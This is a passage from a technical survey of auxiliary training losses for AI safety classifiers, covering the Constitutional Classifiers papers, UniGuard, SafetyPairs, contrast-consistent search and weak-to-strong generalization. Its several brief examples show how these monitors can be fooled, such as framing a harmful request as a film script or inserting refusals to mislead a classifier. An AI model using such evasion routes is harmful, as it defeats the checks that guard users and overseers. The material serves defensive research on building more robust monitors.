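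| Training | Tight limit (sum of 0.1) | Loose limit (sum of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 64.15 | 48.30 |
| Classification and reconstruction | 94.02 | 0.00 |

Under the loose limit, adding the reconstruction loss made the classifier much worse. It got every example in its worst group wrong, so it must have relied almost entirely on the shortcut.

The 94.02% is higher than the data, as described, should allow. With a core variance of 0.6, no linear classifier can be expected to exceed about 90% on its worst group, and chance variation in 1,000 test points is too small to explain the difference. The result would make sense if 0.6 were the standard deviation. The ideal weights would then be 0.576 and, with a shortcut standard deviation of 0.1, 0.502, so the argument would still hold.

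### When the shortcut varies more

The argument depends on both features having the same averages and on the shortcut having the lower variance. Changing either assumption can reverse the result:

| Shortcut feature | Core weight | Shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on ±1, variance 0.1 (original) | 0.615 | 0.524 |
| Centred on ±1, variance 3 | 0.615 | 0.800 |
| Original shortcut multiplied by 3 | 0.615 | 0.908 |

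In the middle row, the shortcut is so noisy that representing it does little to reduce the classification loss. Reconstruction still pushes the encoder to represent it, and under a tight limit the shortcut could displace the core feature that the classifier would otherwise have used.

The bottom row is more worrying. Multiplying a feature by 3 doesn't change how well it predicts the label, but it raises E[x²] from 1.1 to 9.9. Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on a feature when it is scaled up this way. Classification and reconstruction would then both favour the shortcut, and limiting capacity would make the problem worse.

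Whether text prediction helps a safety classifier therefore depends on the shortcut. A single word such as "counterfeit" fits the original model fairly well, because it is a clean signal that accounts for little of the variation between requests. Style and topic account for more of it. Knowing that a text is a role-play script helps to predict nearly all of its words, and knowing that a request concerns printing helps to predict "printer" and "notes". Knowing the person's aim may help with only one or two words. Ten of the twelve words in the printer request are the same in its harmless counterpart, so an encoder with little capacity could keep the topic, predict most of the text and lose the difference that determines the verdict. The In-N-Out theorem rules out this failure by assuming that the auxiliary target depends on all the features the label needs.

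### Results on toxic comments

Kulkarni and colleagues then moved to real data, where nobody can read off which part of the encoder represents which feature. They fine-tuned BERT on text while it continued to predict masked words from the same training examples, and did the equivalent for images. In place of a fixed limit on the encoder, they added a penalty on the size of the activations just before the heads:

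L = L_main + λ · L_text + λ_reg · (size of the activations)

Both weights were chosen from about 0.37, 1 and 2.72, and each result is an average over five training runs. The main comparison is with Just Train Twice, which trains a classifier, then trains again with more weight on the training examples the first classifier got wrong. BR-DRO also gives hard examples more weight, but limits how complex the weighting can be. Group DRO directly minimises the loss on the worst group, so it needs a group label for every training example. The other methods use group labels only on validation data, to choose the final model. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations.

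| Method | CivilComments | MNLI | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 85.4 ± 1.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 85.9 ± 2.5 |
| BR-DRO | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.8 | 86.7 ± 1.3 |
| Text or image loss with penalty | 68.2 ± 3.2 | 69.7 ± 1.5 | 87.5 ± 2.7 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 93.9 ± 0.7 |

CivilComments is the closest to a safety task. Its groups combine the toxicity label with mentions of eight identities. The auxiliary loss raised worst-group accuracy by 6.9 points, nearly as much as training with full group labels did. Its 0.4-point lead over Just Train Twice is well within the variation between runs. Differences in tuning could also account for some of the 6.9-point gain, because the figures for the classification loss, Just Train Twice and Group DRO on this dataset come from another team's experiments.

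A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Kulkarni and colleagues ran every version themselves on 5% of the CivilComments data, which left 13,770 training comments. They also selected the final model a second time without any group labels, using average validation accuracy instead.

| Training on the small subset | Worst group, selected without group labels | Worst group, selected with group labels | Average, selected with group labels |
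|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 51.6 ± 5.6 | 67.4 ± 2.1 | 81.4 ± 1.0 |
| + penalty | 51.6 ± 4.0 | 66.3 ± 1.6 | 80.3 ± 0.7 |
| + masked words | 58.3 ± 6.6 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 80.3 ± 0.7 |
| + masked words and penalty | 53.7 ± 4.3 | 69.4 ± 1.7 | 82.0 ± 0.5 |

Here the full method gained only 2.0 points with group labels and 2.1 without. With five runs each, a 2.0-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive evidence of a real improvement at best. Without group labels, masked-word prediction alone did better than the full method, the opposite of what the two-feature model predicts. The spreads are wide enough that this could be chance, but across all settings tested, a stronger penalty tended to go with lower worst-group accuracy on these comments, while on Waterbirds it went with higher accuracy. The theory's claim that capacity has to be limited therefore has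 little support on text.

How the final model was chosen mattered far more than the auxiliary loss. Using group labels to choose it raised the ordinary classifier's worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 67.4%. A developer who can label a few thousand validation examples by group should probably do that before adding a text loss.

Pretraining turned out to be essential for the method's advantage over Just Train Twice. When the researchers trained the networks from scratch on the small subset, the results were as follows:

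| Training from scratch | Selected without group labels | Selected with group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 31.1 ± 7.2 | 54.0 ± 3.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 34.9 ± 8.9 | 58.7 ± 1.3 |
| Masked words and penalty | 31.3 ± 7.6 | 56.2 ± 0.9 |

On Waterbirds, the reversal was much larger. Just Train Twice reached 49.9% with group labels, and the full method reached only 12.0%. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a network can't learn to reconstruct its inputs well from such small datasets, and that a task it performs badly can't steer it away from the shortcut. A simpler explanation, from the preservation argument, is that a network trained from scratch has no pretrained features to preserve. The artificial experiment supports this a little. Its tiny model benefited from reconstruction without any pretraining, so if choosing the core feature were the main effect on real data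 too, some of the benefit should have survived without pretraining.

The type of text prediction also has to suit the model. During pretraining, BERT learned to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. When the researchers replaced this task with next-word prediction, worst-group accuracy was 50.9% without group labels and 67.3% with them, slightly below the classifier with no auxiliary loss. They recommend continuing the model's pretraining task, which for most current language models is next-word prediction.

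### Text prediction in safety classifiers

At least one safety classifier from a major laboratory has used such a loss. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained classifiers to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads a chatbot's output as it appears and estimates at every token whether the complete output will be harmful. Its loss is

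L = λ · L_next-token + Σ L_verdict

where the sum covers the verdicts at all tokens. The paper says that the next-token loss is there "for regularization", following an early language-model study. Because this classifier gives a verdict at every token, the text loss can't swamp a single verdict as it did in Martin and Roger's mixed training.

The paper gives no value for λ, and its experiments on classifier design don't include a version without the text loss. The complete system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the unguarded model, but this comparison doesn't show whether the text loss contributed.

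Another of the paper's experiments also bears on feature preservation. The researchers compared adding a new output head with having the language model write its verdict as the next token. The written verdict worked better for classifying both inputs and outputs. They suggest this is because writing a verdict is closer to the pretraining task and because the new head's extra parameters may overfit. The result also fits the distortion theory, since a written verdict needs no untrained head. They still used the new head for outputs because it made token-by-token scoring simpler.

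In the other experiment, the researchers started from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The base model, which had only been pretrained, made a better classifier than the chat model, which had also been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Further training to help even with harmful requests reduced performance again. The researchers think the chat model had already learned a different definition of harm, one that might, for example, treat all discussion of explosives as dangerous when the classifier needed to flag only chemical weapons. A text loss that preserved this model's features could also preserve that unwanted definition, so the choice of starting model matters as much as the decision to preserve its features.

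The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes no text-prediction loss. Its larger classifiers judge a response together with the request that prompted it. For the first of these, the researchers reused their standard input classifier, a type trained in the 2025 paper to output its verdict as a token. The successor's probe uses only a classification loss, with more weight on the tokens where it most strongly predicts harm. Like other linear probes, it has no encoder of its own for a text loss to protect.

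*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) makes reconstruction the training objective instead of an auxiliary loss. Its classifier, LLaDA-Guard, starts from an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked words. During fine-tuning, it learns to reconstruct texts given their safety labels. Such a model can classify a text by checking which label gives the lower reconstruction loss. Suppose the printer request has a total reconstruction loss of 30 with the label "harmful" and 32 with the label "harmless". If both labels are equally common, the probability that the request is harmful is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88.

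Comparing the reconstruction loss under each label avoids one weakness of ordinary text prediction. Words that are equally likely under both labels cancel out, so the ten words that the printer request shares with its counterpart matter only if the label changes how predictable they are. LLaDA-Guard had the best average rank on seven held-out benchmarks, ahead of ordinary classifiers built on stronger base models, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0875. This suggests that reconstruction can work for safety classification, although the base models differ in more than their training objective.

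The paper argues that having to account for every word stops the classifier from relying on a few telling ones. That should help with a shortcut such as the word "counterfeit", but it may not help when the harmful and harmless training texts differ in style. Each word would then add a little evidence based on style rather than harm, so a long text could receive a very confident verdict. A developer could test for this by rewriting harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and checking whether their scores rise.

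## Rewarding agreement between versions of the same case

A reconstruction loss rewards an encoder for keeping whatever varies between texts, including their style. An agreement loss can instead discourage a classifier from relying on anything that changes between versions of the same case. The developer collects several versions, such as the printer request and a paraphrase of it, and penalises the classifier for treating them differently.

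### Matching pairs

Two versions of a case form a matching pair if they should get the same verdict. If a linear classifier gives an input x the score w · x, the scores of two versions x₁ and x₂ differ by w · d, where d = x₁ − x₂. A loss of (w · d)² therefore pushes down the weights on the features that changed. If one version is a paraphrase that only adds the word "counterfeit", the loss is zero only when that word has zero weight. Features that both versions share cancel out in d, so pairing a case with its paraphrase doesn't stop the classifier from relying on their shared topic.

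A consistency loss compares the classifier's outputs for different versions of the same case. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested a form that averages the predictions for all versions, then adds up the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the average and each prediction. If the printer request scores 0.9 and its paraphrase 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the loss is 0.31 + 0.19 = 0.50. If both score 0.9, the loss is zero, but it is also zero if both score 0.1. A classifier that gives every request the same score therefore has zero loss, so a consistency loss can't work without a main loss.

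A contrastive loss compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that the encoder produces for each version. It pulls matching versions together and pushes everything else in the batch away:

L_ctr = −ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between an example and its matching version, the sum covers every example in the comparison, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose τ is 0.07 and the printer request has a similarity of 0.6 with an agent transcript of the same case, 0.8 with the harmless request about stage money, and 0.1 with an unrelated text. The loss is 2.91, because the request's nearest neighbour is a text with similar words and the opposite verdict. If training swaps the first two similarities, the loss falls to 0.06. Giving every text the same embedding no longer keeps the loss low, because the non-matching texts would then be as close as the matching one.

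### Why extra labelled versions are not enough to test the loss

A developer could label the paraphrase as harmful and add it to the training data. The main loss would then penalise a wrong verdict on either version, and a classifier that learned both labels would give both versions the same verdict. Once both scores are close to 1, the consistency loss is close to zero. It can have more effect on cases that nobody has labelled, or early in training while the versions still get different scores.

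The contrastive loss can stay high even when every verdict is right. For example, an encoder might put prompts in one region and agent transcripts in another, with a separate boundary between safe and unsafe in each. Unlike the main loss, the contrastive loss penalizes this separation. A classifier with a single boundary may work better on a new format, but to test this, researchers have to train on the same versions with and without the agreement loss.

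### UniGuard's cases and losses

UniGuard directly tests this idea on a safety classifier. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets, keeping the original user prompts and any available assistant responses. They then used a language model without refusal training to write longer versions. The dataset contains 1,000 prompts, 496 responses, 1,000 conversations, 3,992 transcripts of single agents using tools and 1,994 transcripts of several agents working together.

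These are looser matches than paraphrases. The generator must write a new case with the same kind of failure, without copying the source. The label also depends on the format, since it describes what the user wants in a prompt but what the agent did in a transcript. Two versions match only if they come from the same case and have the same label, so a transcript in which the agent safely declines to print the notes would not match the harmful printer request.

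The classifier starts from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. A new layer combines the hidden states of all tokens into one embedding, and a linear head gives the verdict. The total loss is

L = L_cls + 0.3 · L_ctr + L_cal

L_cls is the usual cross-entropy on the verdict, and L_ctr is the contrastive loss above, averaged over matching versions. L_cal is a calibration loss:

L_cal = 0.2 · max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

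where c is the classifier's confidence in its verdict on one version, and r is the average probability it gives to the correct label on the matching versions. If it is 95% confident about the prompt but gives the correct label only 60% on the matching transcript, the first term is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. Overconfidence costs twice as much as underconfidence because an operator can send uncertain cases to a person.

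The researchers tested UniGuard on three benchmarks that its base model was not built for. ATBench contains long agent transcripts in an unfamiliar format. PolicyGuardBench pairs agent transcripts with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs other interactions with one. UniGuard's training data contains no such policies.

### What the data and the losses contributed

The table gives F1 on each benchmark, followed by the average F1 and the average expected calibration error (ECE), all in percent.

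| Training losses | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average F1 | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Classification and contrastive | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| Classification and calibration | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| All three | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 7.9 |

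Of the 45.1 points that UniGuard gained in average F1, 32.1 (about 70%) came from ordinary training on the new versions, together with the new output layers. The contrastive loss added 13.5 points, and the calibration loss subtracted 0.5. The contrastive loss is still one of the larger effects of an auxiliary objective on a safety classifier, and the comparison is fair because the training texts are the same.

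Without the contrastive loss, the calibration loss lowered average F1 by 7.5 points and F1 on PolicyGuardBench by 17.4. One possible reason is that its formula uses the classifier's confidence in whichever verdict it gives, even a wrong one. If the classifier wrongly calls a transcript safe with 60% confidence but labels the matching prompt correctly with 90% confidence, the second term rewards it for becoming more confident in its mistake. The contrastive loss may reduce this problem by making such disagreements rarer.

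However, that can't easily explain the size of the effect. With the published weights, the classification loss always outweighs the calibration loss on a single example. When a verdict is correct, the calibration loss can cancel at most 38% of the classification loss's pull towards greater confidence. It is therefore surprising both that the calibration loss lowered F1 by 7.5 points and that it cut ECE from 30.0 to 7.9. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, so a replication would be valuable.

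Developers can also correct confidence after training. Thermometer, a small model that learns how much to rescale another model's confidence, brought average ECE to about 10 and left F1 almost unchanged. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant, brought average ECE to 18.5. An operator who mainly wants calibrated scores could get most of the benefit this way without risking less accurate verdicts.

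The calibration loss did make a confidence threshold transfer better. Pham and colleagues chose thresholds on development data so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of cases itself and defer the rest. On the three benchmarks, the version trained with the loss decided 73% to 78% of cases, while the version trained without it decided only 34% to 42%. The second version had higher F1 on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer, so the F1 scores don't show which version was better at recognising its own errors.

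Without precision and recall, the F1 scores can't rule out that some of UniGuard's improvement on the two agent benchmarks comes from flagging more often. The base model scored 9.8 and 4.3, so it correctly flagged very little. If half of a benchmark is unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 67, about the same as UniGuard's scores.

### What the contrastive loss taught the encoder

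After training with all three losses, a text's nearest neighbour came from the same case 43% of the time, compared with 18% without the contrastive loss and 3% for the base model. This confirms that the contrastive loss pulled versions of a case together, but a shared subject could be enough to identify a case. An encoder could match many versions of the printer request because they involve banknotes and printers, without representing anyone's aim.

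UniGuard's data offer some protection against this. The agent transcripts are almost evenly split between safe and unsafe, with about two of each per case, and the loss pushes versions with different labels apart even when they share a case. But the loss can only separate a case's safe and unsafe versions when both are in the same batch. Each batch has 16 groups of two matching versions, so if the groups are drawn at random from about 2,000, this would rarely happen.

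The researchers also tried other agreement losses. As described, these omit the calibration loss, so they should be compared with 55.7 for classification alone and 69.2 with the contrastive loss. A consistency loss reached 68.4, and a triplet loss, which compares one matching and one non-matching version at a time, reached 69.1. Rewarding agreement between outputs therefore gives most of the benefit, even without pushing cases apart. But pulling all unsafe examples towards one centre and all safe examples towards another gave only 49.6. An encoder trained this way has to discard every difference between fraud and violence, for instance, and those differences may be useful under a new policy.

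Removing prompts, responses or conversations from the training data lowered the score by less than 0.3 points in each case. Removing single-agent transcripts lowered it by 3.2 points, and removing multi-agent transcripts lowered it by 2.0. UniGuard seems to have learned to judge agents mostly from agent transcripts rather than by generalizing from prompts. On eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses, F1 fell by 0.35 points on average.

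Pham and colleagues limit their claim about UniGuard to the kinds of input they studied, which excludes entirely new kinds of harm, tools or policies. They also warn that synthetic transcripts may be simpler than real ones.

### Pairs that differ only in the harm

Rewarding agreement can stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut, but it doesn't identify the core feature. To identify it, a developer needs two nearly identical cases with different verdicts, like the twins in Wu and Wei's dataset. In the linear example, the harmful version has to score higher than the harmless one by some margin, so w · d has to be large instead of zero. The classifier can only achieve this by putting weight on whatever differs between the two.

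In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made 1,510 such pairs of images. They started with real unsafe images, each with a written policy and a reason the image violates it. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for removing the unsafe part, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture, and an image model carried it out. GPT-4o then answered about five yes-or-no questions to check that the edit had changed what it should and nothing else. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest.

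Eight general models that accept images were on average 3.3 points less accurate on the pairs than on the dataset from which the unsafe images came, and none exceeded 73%. GPT-4o fell from 68.1% to 63.1%. The most common error was to call both images safe. LLaVA 1.5 was more likely to make errors when its image encoder gave the two images similar embeddings.

The researchers also trained linear probes on four image encoders with 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited safe versions of the unsafe images improved performance on held-out real images. They used no auxiliary loss, so the improvement came from training the main objective on better examples. Because the training sets were so small, some of the improvement may also have come from simply having more images.

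Every edited image in this dataset is safe, so a classifier could learn to recognise traces of the image editor and call those images safe. This would inflate its score on the edited pairs without helping it on real images. Editing some safe images without changing their verdict would break the correlation. Those edits would form matching pairs with the originals, so the two kinds of pair can offset each other's weaknesses.

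### Contrast-consistent search

For truth, researchers have tried to use pairs with opposite labels without knowing which member is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). They write each question twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻), and train a linear probe on a frozen model's activations. The probe gives each version a probability p of being true, with the loss

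L_CCS = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is lowest when the probabilities add up to one. Assigning 0.5 to everything would achieve that, so the second term rewards confidence. If "Is grass green? Yes" gets 0.9 and "Is grass green? No" gets 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both get 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word, which a probe could learn to detect instead of truth. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". The loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means true, so in their evaluation they chose whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

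Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Most encouragingly, prompts full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on that model, which went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

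### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss isn't specific to truth. A probe can minimize it by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. If h is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, the probe can output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, as a perfect truth probe would.

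A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p with 1 − p for both versions of a question reverses the probe's answer but leaves a symmetrical form of the loss unchanged. Doing this for selected questions can turn one probe into any other classifier without changing that loss. The theorems show only that such classifiers exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, so what it learns depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

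The researchers then tested this on language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. CCS's accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. In another, the prompt reported what a character, Alice, thought of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

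In a subtler experiment, the prompt stated that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not give her opinion of the text in question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Jayabahu's ally conversations have the same ambiguity between truth and another label, but that ambiguity comes from the choice of examples, whereas the CCS loss itself allows a probe to learn either label.

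CCS also made much the same predictions as a simpler method that finds the direction in which the pairs' activations differ most and ignores consistency. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why. On five datasets where CCS worked well, its average accuracy was 96%, compared with 94% using only the confidence term and 65% using only the consistency term. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Without it, the probe can satisfy the consistency term by using a direction in which they hardly vary, so that all the probabilities are near 0.5.

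They instead measure inconsistency relative to the total variation in each direction. This has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights, and accuracy is similar to that of CCS. The method also showed that CCS is unreliable on datasets whose pairs differ in more than one feature. Improving the loss can't identify which of those features a developer wanted.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) used CCS to examine whether models separate harmful statements from safe counterparts. Some of the pairs differ only by the word "not". Any use of CCS needs a control like the one in this paper, which replaced "not" with a meaningless string. Scores fell in the models that had separated the statements well, which suggests that those probes were responding to the negation and not just to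 an additional word.

### Adding the truth loss to labelled data

A developer who has some labels can use CCS as an auxiliary objective. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a weighted sum of an ordinary loss on easy labelled comparisons of numbers and the CCS loss on harder unlabelled questions. The labels might help rule out irrelevant features, and the unlabelled questions might help identify which features matter in the harder task. The combination sometimes worked better than either method alone, but not reliably.

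Prominent features caused problems for nearly every method tested. When a prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than two points. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt contained a question about whether the statement was factually correct.

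Rare harms were also difficult to detect. The researchers trained probes to separate malicious commands from safe ones, using training sets in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. No method that used these sets had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on the number comparisons reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter model. The methods were also overconfident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer.

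Newer methods apply the consistency requirement to the labels instead of to a probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm in which a model labels a dataset, repairs logical contradictions among the labels, then repeatedly trains on part of the data and relabels the rest. Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that uses less compute, and it had similar difficulties with prominent features. Labels based on a speaker's politics can be as consistent and as easy to predict from one another as labels based on truth.

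### Rewarding a model's agreement with itself

The auxiliary confidence loss rewards agreement between a model's prediction and a rounded copy of that prediction. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues developed it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) for cases where the labels come from a weaker supervisor. They trained small models on correct labels, then used their predictions to train much larger models. The hope is that the large model can already do the task and will learn from the labels which task to do, without copying their mistakes.

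*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) gives the loss as

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f_t)

where CE is cross-entropy, f is the large model's prediction, f_w is the weak label, and f_t is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α is 0.75 for large models and 0.5 for others. This is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f_t. Suppose the weak supervisor gives the printer request a 0.2 probability of being harmful, the large model gives it 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80, so the large model becomes more confident that the request is harmful, against its supervisor's advice. If it had started at 0.4, the target would have been 0.05.

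The loss therefore reinforces whatever the model already tends to predict. Burns and colleagues measured the benefit as the share recovered of the accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and a large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is 60% accurate, and the large model reaches 90% with correct labels and 75% with the supervisor's labels, the share is 50%. Across 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest model, the confidence loss raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. The large model also copied fewer of its supervisor's errors.

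The loss slightly reduced performance when the student was small, and it didn't help on every dataset. Burns and colleagues also note that the large models had been trained on a lot of human writing about these tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later replicated the work with other models and found only a slight improvement from the confidence loss. Reversing the roles of the prediction and the weak label in the cross-entropy helped more consistently.

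Weak supervision is less reliable on unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a weak image classifier to label images with 19 kinds of distortion absent from its training data. For 11 of them, the strong model trained on those labels did worse than the weak classifier. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors, outperformed the alternatives, including the confidence loss, by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong weak labels on such data can completely destabilise the strong model's training.

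Shortcuts create a related problem. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed a weak teacher and a strong student whose training sets can contain different shares of a minority group, such as harmful requests without the word "counterfeit". In their linear model, the student always outperforms the teacher if the shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and more labels may not restore it. By that measure, a mismatch between 5% and 50% is 81 times as harmful as one between 5% and 10%.

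Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about. This improved results on several image datasets with known shortcuts, without any group labels. Like the confidence loss, it assumes that the student's predictions are better than its teacher's. This is true by design in their theory, where the student's pretrained features separate the core feature from the shortcut more cleanly than the teacher's do. If a safety classifier is confident because of the word "counterfeit", both methods would strengthen that shortcut.

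The threshold t is another risk for safety classifiers. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), the original method sets t so that half of each batch is above it, which suits the roughly balanced datasets that Burns and colleagues used. But if only 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, at least 490 harmless ones would get "harmful" as their self-generated target. A developer would instead have to set t from an estimate of how common harmful requests are, and for rare attacks that estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten.

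## How auxiliary tasks add shortcuts, and losses that try to remove them

A confidence loss can strengthen a shortcut that a classifier already uses, and an auxiliary task can give it a new one. Training on the auxiliary task makes the feature that the auxiliary head needs prominent in the shared encoder. If that feature also predicts the main label in the training data, the main head can use it too. The classifier then performs worse in deployment if the auxiliary and main labels are no longer correlated.

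Refusal prediction could cause this problem. Suppose a classifier reads a whole conversation and judges whether the user's request was harmful, while an auxiliary head predicts whether the assistant refused. To predict refusals, the encoder has to represent phrases such as "I can't help". Half the training requests are harmful, and the assistant refused 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. In deployment, someone gets an assistant to answer the printer request by presenting it as part of a film script.

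Suppose the wording of that request alone implies a 0.8 probability of harm, or odds of 4 to 1. In the training data, the assistant is nine times as likely to answer a harmless request without refusing as a harmful one. A classifier that combines this evidence optimally for the training data divides the odds by nine, which gives a probability of 0.31. It would then pass the request because the assistant had answered it, even though an operator most needs a warning when the assistant has answered a harmful request.

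This example is only an illustration, since WildGuard is vulnerable to inserted refusals but Feng and colleagues traced that weakness to its training data, not its refusal task. Unlike in overflowing and sticking, where a classifier answers the wrong question, the classifier here answers the right question but relies on the wrong evidence.

### When the labels of two tasks are correlated

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give a causal account of the problem in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*. They treat each input as the product of several factors, such as the object and background of a photograph, and each task's label depends on only some of them. An encoder trained on one task can discard the other factors, but a shared encoder has to keep every factor that any of its tasks needs. If most training photographs of cows show pastures, a model that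 learns to recognise both animals and scenes has to represent the pasture, and can then use it to predict the cow.

Their proof concerns two yes-or-no tasks, a and b, which depend on separate factors F_a and F_b. Let m be the probability that the two labels agree. Unless m is exactly 0.5, the most accurate classifier for task a on the training distribution gives some weight to F_b. Even when m is 0.5, a classifier trained on limited data will give F_b some weight because of noise.

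The proof doesn't show that multitask training is worse than single-task training. F_b would be just as predictive for a single-task model trained on the same examples, because the correlation is in the data. But in multitask training, the auxiliary task has already trained the encoder to extract F_b, which in Hermann and colleagues' terms raises the feature's availability without changing its predictivity. Only an experiment can show how much the added availability matters.

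Hu and colleagues used two artificial datasets, so they knew which factors determined each label. Multi-SEM consists of numerical features, and each Multi-MNIST image shows two handwritten digits side by side. To measure a model's reliance on irrelevant factors, they calculated how strongly its output responded to each factor, then took the share of the total that came from factors that don't determine the label.

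| Dataset | Training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Reliance on irrelevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM | Single task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 12.8% |
| Multi-SEM | Multitask | 93.6% | 88.2% | 24.6% |
| Multi-MNIST | Single task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 26.1% |
| Multi-MNIST | Multitask | 98.7% | 84.6% | 32.8% |

The multitask models fitted the training data slightly better, so difficulty in training them can't explain their lower validation accuracy. On Multi-MNIST, the classifier for the right-hand digit relied more on the left-hand digit after multitask training.

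The gap between multitask and single-task models grew with the number of tasks. With eight tasks, multitask models had 71.9% validation accuracy and 59.4% reliance on irrelevant factors, compared with 79.7% and 43.5% for single-task models. The paper reports these results as coming from Multi-SEM, but the figures for two tasks match those for Multi-MNIST, so it is unclear which dataset was used. The single-task models also got worse as the number of tasks rose, so sharing an encoder accounts for only part of the multitask models' decline.

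### Routing each task to its own features

Hu and colleagues' remedy, MT-CRL, replaces the single shared encoder with several modules. Each task has a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each module. One penalty discourages correlation between the modules' outputs, and another encourages each task to use few modules while keeping all modules in use.

A third penalty compares datasets in which the correlation between the labels may differ. It penalises differences between the datasets in the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. In the refusal example, a module that represents refusals would lower the main loss on ordinary conversations but raise it on conversations where the assistant had answered harmful requests, so the penalty should reduce the main task's reliance on that module.

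They tested MT-CRL on five datasets of images and film ratings. The table shows the relative change in performance from ordinary multitask training on the same architecture. Gradient reversal, explained below, is one of the methods they compared.

| Method | Multi-MNIST | MovieLens | Taskonomy | CityScape | NYUv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task training | +3.3% | +0.2% | −2.5% | −2.4% | −12.2% | −2.7% |
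| Gradient reversal | +4.1% | +0.4% | +1.2% | +0.3% | −0.4% | +1.1% |
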